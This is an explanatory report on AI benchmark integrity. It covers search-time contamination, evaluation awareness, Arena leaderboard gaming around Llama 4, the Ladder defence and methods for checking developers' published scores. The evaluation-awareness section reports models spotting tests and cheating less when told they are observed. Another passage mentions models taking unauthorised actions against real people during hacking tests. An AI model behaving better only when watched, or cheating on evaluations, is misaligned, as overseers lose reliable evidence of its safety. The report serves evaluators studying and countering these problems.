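Half a point probably understates how much leaked material raised the scores. The check recognised only copies on Hugging Face with the benchmark's name in the address, and answers also appear elsewhere. Scores also fell when the agents could use only pages from before the exam's release, but some of the pages they lost may have been legitimate sources. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts cases where an agent finds information about the benchmark or the background to a question, which can help even without the answer.

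### How evaluators try to stop it

The simplest remedy is to disconnect the model from the internet. CAISI, the American institute, announced in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it would run coding tests fully offline. In hacking tests, models can still install software and visit approved websites. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access. The benchmark's instructions didn't specify whether to allow it, so CAISI had to read others' transcripts to learn that they ran the test without it.

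AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported in October that it had also strengthened its isolation and monitoring after models took unauthorised actions against real people during tests.

Offline tests may understate how useful a model is, because customers use models with internet access, and a programmer who looks up documentation isn't cheating. CAISI's approved list is a reasonable compromise, though someone has to keep it up to date.

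Clearer instructions help too. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench forbade models from looking up more information about a flaw, although human researchers would normally download the software and study it. It also didn't require models to use that flaw. The new prompt allows the download and warns that bringing the server down without using the flaw counts as a failure.

Evaluators still have to check whether models followed the rules. CAISI has several AI models read each transcript, gives them the intended solution for comparison, and has people confirm the cases they flag. Evaluators can then discard the run or mark it as a failure. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its figures. Manual review is more reassuring than a score alone, but it is slow, and AISI warns that pressure to publish quickly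 may make it hard to keep up.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for safety scores, which are supposed to predict how a model will behave outside tests. A model that behaves well only during tests gets a misleadingly high score. If a developer's training teaches a model to recognise tests, its safety score can rise without any improvement in how it treats customers.

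In December 2026, AISI published new evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 concluded each time that it was in a test, or that it behaved differently as a result. If a model wondered about this just as often while working for customers, its test results might still be a good guide to its behaviour. Such figures are more informative with a comparison. In Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, for example, 52% of samples showed clear signs of suspicion, while none of the comparison samples did.

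Other measurements give very different numbers because they count different things. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so an evaluator who looked only for open statements would have missed nearly all of it. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company barely estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

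*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If a model recognised half of its safety tests unaided, and in those tests behaved as Fable 5.2 did after the added line, it would cheat in about 20% of test runs, compared with 34% in real use.

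The experiment took only a couple of days and changed one line in one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a much stronger hint than most tests contain. Still, the method takes so little work that any evaluator could copy it. If evaluators ran the same scenario with stronger and weaker hints and published both results, readers could judge a safety score better than they can from a count of how often the model mentioned being tested.

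Until evaluators do this routinely, a safety test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it seems. AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

### What a report has to state

The international network's guidance amounts to a checklist for reports, although parts of it concern only what evaluators should record. A reader needs to know:

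- what ability the test measures, and what it leaves out
- the exact model version, its host, and whether its safeguards were on
- the prompts and settings, including those the evaluator tried and dropped
- the number of attempts at each question and the rule for combining them
- the scoring criteria, and how well an automated grader agreed with people
- the margin of error
- any sign that the model recognised the test

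The guidance does not fully cover agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. OpenAI's playbook fills much of this gap by adding the harness, tools, retries and cost to what a report should include. A report should also explain how the evaluator looked for cheating and how confirmed cases changed the score, as METR's report on GPT-5.4 did.

Secrecy is a poor reason to omit most details of how a test was run and scored, because an evaluator can report its settings and error margin without revealing any questions. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a Canadian government institute has argued for maximum transparency, withholding only details that could help someone cause harm or contaminate a test.

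The network doesn't say what evaluators with little money should do first. Most of the settings are already in their records, so publishing them costs almost nothing, and the margin of error takes a minute to calculate. Reading transcripts costs the most. An evaluator that can't afford to read them all could start with the tasks on which a model did unexpectedly well.

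## Setting the rules for leaderboard submissions

An evaluator can test every model the same way and still publish a misleading ranking if it lets developers enter many versions of a model and reveal only the best result. The outside test then makes gaming easier, because it supplies the scores the developer picks from. The best-documented example is Arena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. Arena also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.

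### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena could rank models by the share of votes they win, but that would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, π. The chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

and Arena's software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B and 2.25 times as strong as C, so it should win 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of votes against C, even if the two never meet. Arena reports strengths on the scale used in chess, where a tenfold difference is 400 points. On that scale each 60–40 result is worth about 70 points, and A is 141 points above C.

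Ratings at the top of Arena's leaderboard are close. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model won only 58% of votes against the 20th. That is a gap of 56 rating points, or about 3 per place, so a little luck or tuning can move a model several places. Rigged votes could do the same. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even an impartial leaderboard stays open to manipulation as long as it relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

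### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta advertised it with an Arena rating of 1417, which belonged to "an experimental chat version". That rating put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Slashdot's *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks*. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported the new rank and cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal.

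Meta told The Verge that it tries out many versions and that the Llama 4 version it entered on Arena was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out in Meta's defence that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. His denial addresses a different accusation, because a model can learn to please voters without seeing any test questions.

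Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and promised to tighten its rules. Yann LeCun later admitted that the team used different models for different benchmarks, which fits this episode. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he also told the Financial Times that Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

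### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Llama 4 was part of a wider problem. Several of them work at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show their models to voters less often than those of commercial rivals. Their data covered about 2 million battles (votes between two models) and 243 models from 42 developers.

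Arena leaves unreleased models out of the data it publishes. To find them, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all from the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta, which brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic labs. These counts are estimates because models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong.

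The researchers also tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A developer that could hide the lower result would have gained several places each time, even though the first two models were identical.

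Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt that voters send it, and each extra variant attracts more prompts. When the researchers went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. These differences arose partly because Arena showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%.

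These prompts are useful because voters repeat some of them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o choosing between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

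| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. This looks like the result of training on the test task with data from Arena.

The last complaint was that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring a model can distort the ratings of those that remain, because the mix of prompts changes over time and the retired model was judged only on the earlier mix. English, for example, fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50% in less than two years. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final order of the others.

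### Arena's reply

Arena's *Our Response* disputes most of this, with mixed success.

Arena's best objection was to a paper's simulation in which private testing added a great deal to a model's rating. Arena said the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that the result depended on this choice. The paper also describes the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

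Arena replied that the ratings of the two identical copies did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only the higher of two ratings benefits from this kind of noise.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants. Smaller developers could easily have missed this right because nobody had written it down. Arena added that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 entry.

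The argument over data shares is mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said open models made up 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together, close to Arena's number. Arena agreed that it shows the best models more often and said this improves the site for users.

Finally, Arena said that the training experiment proved nothing about Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation was measured mostly on models that had not trained for ArenaHard, so it may not hold for one that has. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena, but the doubled win rate on ArenaHard is not an estimate of the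 size of that improvement.

### How much a developer gains by picking the best

The dispute over 11 or 100 points is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Suppose that a developer tests several equally good variants, and that their measured ratings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the highest rating will on average be too high by

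| Variants tested | Average error of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

If adjacent places are 3 points apart, the best of 10 variants would rise about five places by luck alone. Most of that gain comes from the first few variants.

A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for a short test. When a model is closely matched with opponents whose ratings are well known, the standard deviation of its rating is roughly 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. It is 10 points after 1,200 votes, slightly more than the 1,000 votes Arena requires. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, and the best of 50 variants would be rated about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure of 11. For the best of 10 to gain 100 points, the standard deviation would have to be 65. Noise in the votes is far smaller than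 that, so most of the simulated gain must have come from real differences between the variants.

### What fresh votes can and cannot remove

Luck in the private votes does not carry over to new votes, so, as Hays and colleagues point out, the bias from picking the best model would disappear if Arena rated that model only on votes cast after its release. If Arena pools old and new votes, the bias shrinks gradually. A model rated 15 points too high after 1,200 private votes would still be 7.5 points too high after 1,200 new votes and 1.5 points too high after 10,800. The error is largest at launch, when most people look.

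Real differences between variants carry over to fresh votes. Suppose that 27 variants also differ in how much voters like them, again with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best measured rating will be about 28 points above the average variant's true rating. About half of that gap is luck, which fresh votes remove, and the other 14 points are real and will remain. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair if voters want what customers want. But Meta's experimental Maverick would probably have kept most of its high rating however many people voted, because it was better at winning votes. Fresh votes would have helped only if people had voted on the version that Meta released.

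### Arena's rules today

Arena has since adopted a rule against such substitutions. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a leaderboard rating before its model is public must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the entry if the two models differ or if the model is not public within two weeks. If Arena gathered the votes before release, it marks the rating as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many are enough or whether the earlier votes still count after that. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, and only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

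Singh and colleagues had proposed five rules. Arena has clearly adopted only the last.

| Proposed rule | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals | Scores of unreleased models go privately to the developer, which can withdraw a model during the test |
| Cap private variants, for instance at three at a time per developer | As many as Arena's capacity allows |
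| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open models | No quotas |
| Choose the pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually an equal chance for every public model, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also still gives developers conversations from their private tests "to help them improve their models". An earlier version of the policy, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, limited this to 20% of the votes, but the current version mentions no limit. However, Arena has become better at showing uncertainty. Its *Ranking Method* explains that each model now has a rank spread, the best and worst places consistent with the margins of error. Readers who see that a third-place model could rank anywhere from second to ninth are less likely to be impressed by a five-place gain that came from luck.

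### The Ladder

When a leaderboard uses a fixed set of hidden answers, competitors can learn about those answers from their own scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in Kaggle competitions, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see a score each time.

A competitor can raise a leaderboard score without any ability at the task. For a set of yes-or-no questions, the competitor submits many lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and answers each question the way most of those lists do. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random lists, the combined list should get about 57% on the leaderboard, but it would still get 50% on new questions.

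Kaggle's main defence was to limit how often teams could submit. It also rounded scores, but only to five decimal places, which is far too precise to stop the attack. Kaggle based the final ranking on answers it hadn't used for the public scores, so the attack could distort the public leaderboard but not the competition's result.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. If the margin is one point and the best score so far is 70, a submission that scores 70.6 leaves the published score at 70. One that scores 71.2 appears as 71, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. The next submission must then score more than 72 to change the published score. The competitor can therefore no longer see the small differences in score that the attack depends on.

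Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden answers. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), whatever the competitor does. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.4. A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin from the data, at one standard error of the difference in scores between the new submission and the previous best. When they used this version to rerun a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, the ranking barely changed, so honest teams would have lost little.

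The Ladder has two weaknesses. It assumes that each competitor has one account, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. It also cannot eliminate the luck involved in picking the best submission, because that would take new questions. Blum and Hardt proved that with *k* submissions and a fixed set of *n* hidden answers, no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*), even if the competitor chooses all its submissions in advance.

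### Choosing between the rules

The Ladder suits secret tests with a fixed set of questions, such as ARC's semi-private tasks, if developers may submit repeatedly. It suits Arena less well because voters keep writing new prompts. Arena would also have to stop telling developers how their private variants performed, but developers test variants there to get that information.

A limit on submissions is simpler. Cutting Meta's 27 variants to three would have reduced the bias in the example from 20 points to 8. Singh and colleagues want the limit to apply to each developer, because outsiders cannot check whether two entries are different kinds of model. Such a limit is hard on a company that develops many models at once, and a determined company could evade it by submitting through a partner.

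Requiring developers to disclose all their scores lets readers adjust for the bias in the top score, though it doesn't remove that bias. Someone who knew that a rating of 1417 was the best of 27 would trust it less, and could look at the other 26. Developers will object that this reveals unreleased products. Arena could address most of that objection by publishing the scores under codenames on the day the chosen model is released.

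None of this stops a developer from openly releasing several near-identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues simulated this with Arena's ratings from January 2026, and some models rose seven or more places when their developer added a single copy. They propose making developers rank their own models in advance. No model could then get a higher score than one its developer ranked above it. If two copies score 1,390 and 1,410 and the developer ranked the lower-scoring one first, both get 1,390. If it ranked the higher-scoring one first, its best score is 1,410. On average, a developer gains almost nothing by adding a second copy. It could still rank its models dishonestly to protect one it wants to promote, so Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring its ranking of any two models that the votes already clearly separate.

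The most useful change for Arena would be to base official ratings only on votes for the released model, and to publish the number of private variants and their scores at launch. Developers could then no longer get a higher rating by testing many variants and keeping the luckiest score. A cap on the number of private variants would still be worthwhile, because each one gives its developer more of the voters' prompts to train on.

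## Checking a developer's published score

Leaderboard rules protect people who compare many models at once. A buyer or journalist more often has one number from a launch post and has to decide whether to believe it. The check has five steps:

1. Find the exact claim and save a copy of it.
2. Write down the settings behind the score, including the version of the benchmark.
3. Look for an outside run, and note where its settings differ.
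4. Compare the gap between the two scores with the sampling error.
5. Try the model on new or reworded questions of the same kind.

The first four steps need only published documents. The fifth needs access to the model and some money, so it makes sense to leave it until last.

### The exact claim

Saving a copy of a launch post is worthwhile because these posts change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra. On one evaluation, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m. on launch day, 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was more than a point higher in the live post than in the draft that journalists received. OpenAI said that it always verifies scores before publication and that adjustments between draft and final version are normal. This addresses the change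 from the draft, but not the changes to Fable 5.1's score after publication.

The claim also includes what the developer says the score means. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest asking what the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Their example is GPQA, a science benchmark on which experts with doctorates score 65%. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives less support to a claim about science in general, because the test omits fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. It gives very little support to a claim of graduate-level reasoning, which would need evidence from outside science, such as logic puzzles. Rerunning the benchmark checks only the score, which a developer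 could cite for any of these claims.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI's o3 is a good example because the developer's score and the outside score were far apart. In December 2024 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that every model then available solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI had paid for. With o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", OpenAI was getting "over 25%", he said, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on the 18th of that month Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released model, as Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3*.

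Chen said he was describing an internal model running on a great deal of computing power. The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch found later. Headlines about a drop from 25% to 10% compared OpenAI's best setting with one closer to ordinary.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems. An older version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could not tell which reason was correct.

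Simple arithmetic rules out two explanations. Luck is one of them. If OpenAI used the 180 problems, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 180 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 290) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points, and the gap is about four times that. The choice of problems cannot account for the whole gap either, at least if the larger set contains the smaller one. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems has solved 45. Even if it failed all of the other 110, it would score 45/290, or 15.5%, and Epoch measured about 10%.

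That leaves the harness, the computing power and the model itself. OpenAI confirmed that the model had changed. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost, speed and practical use. Outside tests support him. *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* says that ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 in December 2024 on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% when ARC lifted the limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse in ARC's tests. Because ARC, not OpenAI, tested both versions, generous in-house measurement can't explain that drop.

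A change of model doesn't explain all the differences between published and independent scores. When OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, it reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that the model scored only 11% in Epoch's harness. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the hardest problems, almost the same as its overall rate. But when Epoch tested the model at medium effort, it did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two.

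Memorised answers are a poor explanation for the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. OpenAI could have trained on the answers, since it could see most of the solutions, and a suspicious reader might say that a model does equally well on easy and hard problems when it has memorised them. But such a model should have done well in Epoch's run too, unless OpenAI had trained only its internal version on the solutions. Training on the answers would have been harder to spot if the two scores had agreed.

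The comparison with rivals is easier to criticise because the 2% for other models seems to come from Epoch's tests of older models in its own harness. Setting that figure beside o3's 25% mixed a difference between models with a difference in effort. On this evidence, Chen's claim was probably true of the system he described, but it was a poor guide to the product customers got four months later.

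The benchmark has since turned out to be faulty. Epoch AI originally estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In June 2026 it fixed or removed 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones. The errors probably affected both o3 scores, so they don't explain the gap, but they made both 10% and 25% inaccurate measures of the model's mathematical ability. FrontierMath scores from before and after the correction are also not comparable.

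### How often an outside run agrees

The gap for o3 was unusual, at least compared with the gaps on GPQA. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the best model it had run on GPQA Diamond, a shorter version of the benchmark, and compared the score it measured with the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
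| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used another tester's result, which Mistral had endorsed.

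The comparison does rule out large inflation on this benchmark. Epoch's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so the test could detect an error in a single model's score only if it was at least roughly 4 to 6 points. Pooling the eight models gives a more precise estimate. The average gap is 0.7 points with a standard error of about 1, so average inflation of 5 points is very unlikely but 2 points is still possible. The developer's score was higher for six of the eight models. If errors were equally likely in either direction, six or more gaps would favour the developer about 14% of the time.

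Epoch's margins of error are probably wider than they need to be. They appear to include variation from the choice of questions, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so most of that variation cancels out when their scores are compared. If developers published their results for each question, a question-by-question comparison could detect smaller gaps.

This finding can't be assumed to hold for other benchmarks. The harness matters much less for GPQA's multiple-choice questions than for an agent that works on software for hours. An accurate score on one benchmark also reveals little about a developer's other scores. Meta's GPQA figure for Llama 4 Maverick was within the margin of error, but the Arena rating that Meta advertised belonged to a different version of the model.

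The results in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) are less reassuring. The researchers collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. When different organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That figure counts gaps in either direction, and many may come from different settings, so it doesn't show how often scores were inflated. Epoch, by contrast, ran eight well-known models on a simple benchmark in a consistent way.

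Readers usually can't find out whether settings are the cause. Of the results in the collection, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the token limit. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, outside testers provided 16.6% of these details and developers provided none.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection, so the third step of the check would fail for those pairs. That party was sometimes an outside tester, and many of the 5,816 models are too obscure for a second party to bother testing. A reader is much more likely to find a second score for a leading model on a popular benchmark.

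### A search for gaming across benchmarks

Comparing benchmarks with one another is a way to look for gaming without rerunning anything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that each model *m* has a single ability, *C*, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D*. The score then depends on the difference:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*))

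Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply it rises for a given benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

One test for gaming compared two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later: nine on which at least one of eight big developers had published a score, and ten on which none of the eight had. If developers optimise for the benchmarks they report, their models should look more able on the first group.

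The models looked slightly more able, by 0.12 units, which is two to three months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. The researchers then split the benchmarks at random many times. Chance alone produced a difference that large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of optimising for benchmarks or of strategic reporting.

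This doesn't show that developers don't do it. With 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and the small difference it found was in the direction that gaming would produce. The test also couldn't detect gaming that everyone does equally, because if every model gained the same advantage on a benchmark, the benchmark would be estimated as easier and the models' estimated abilities wouldn't change. The researchers also left out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified, because these would have distorted the estimates of general ability. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the study, and two of the five researchers work there.

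The study is better evidence against the more extreme view that benchmark scores have little to do with ability. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, a single number per model explained on average 71% of the variation. A single number would be unlikely to explain that much if each developer were inflating its scores on its own favourite tests.

### Questions the model cannot have seen

Epoch's matching scores on GPQA don't rule out contamination, since the questions are public. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can test the model on equivalent questions it has never seen. A model that has memorised the original test should do worse on these.

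The classic example is GSM1k. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark with about 1,300 test problems. They checked that people found both sets equally hard and that the solutions needed a similar number of steps. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. For a model that gets 80% on both sets, the standard error of the difference is

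√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,300 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a drop of 8. Models that could more readily reproduce GSM8K's problems also tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation. School problems are now too easy to separate leading models, but the method works for any subject if someone pays for new questions and checks their difficulty.

Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. GSM-Plus, a later benchmark, takes problems from GSM8K and changes the numbers or phrasing, or adds irrelevant information. A changed question may be harder even for models that never saw the original, so the tester should compare drops between models. If most models lose 5 points and one loses 15, the extra 10 need an explanation. Even then, a model that has trained on close paraphrases may do well on both versions.

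In the third kind of test, the tester sorts questions by when they first appeared and checks whether the model's accuracy falls on those that appeared after its training data ends. GPT-4's accuracy fell in this way on recent programming problems from Codeforces. Later questions may be harder, so the tester also needs a second model with more recent training data. Suppose model A's data ends in June and model B's in December. Both score 70% on questions from before June. On questions from July to December, A scores 50% and B scores 65%. The questions seem to have become a little harder, but A's score fell 15 points more than B's, and exposure to the questions or their answers is a likely reason.

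This method is weak when the question sets are small. If a model gets about half of 50 old and 50 new questions right, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so only a drop of at least about 20 points would be distinguishable from chance. The tester also has to know when the training data ends, and usually has to rely on the developer for that date.

None of these tests can detect training on the test task, because a model trained on that kind of task will also do well on new questions.

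### When rankings survive and scores do not

Moritz Hardt suggests trusting the order of the models more than their scores. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. To test this idea, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

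A ranking can stay correct when scores are inflated, provided they are inflated by about the same amount. Suppose model A's true score is 80% and model B's is 75%. If competition adds 5 points to each, both published scores are wrong but A still leads. If B's developer prepared for the test and gained 10 points while A's did not, B leads with 85%. Image models of that era were trained on the same data, so their preparation was similar. Developers of language models prepare to different degrees, so a fair ranking has to adjust for the difference.

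His group's remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. In the earlier experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, this removed most of the newer models' apparent advantage. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method more widely, to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the same practice examples, used a separate set of questions to choose each model's best version, and then ran the test.

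They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without practice, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. With practice, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and τ increased for 274 of the 276 combinations of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had been an outlier at 0.23 and rose to 0.74.

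Better agreement doesn't prove that the shared ranking is right, since the practice itself could have made the models behave alike. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence against that possibility. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, before any practice. Among base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking agreed well with the ranking after practice (τ = 0.78). Agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51) among instruction-trained models, which are the ones most people use. The researchers suggest that instruction training itself makes perplexity worse.

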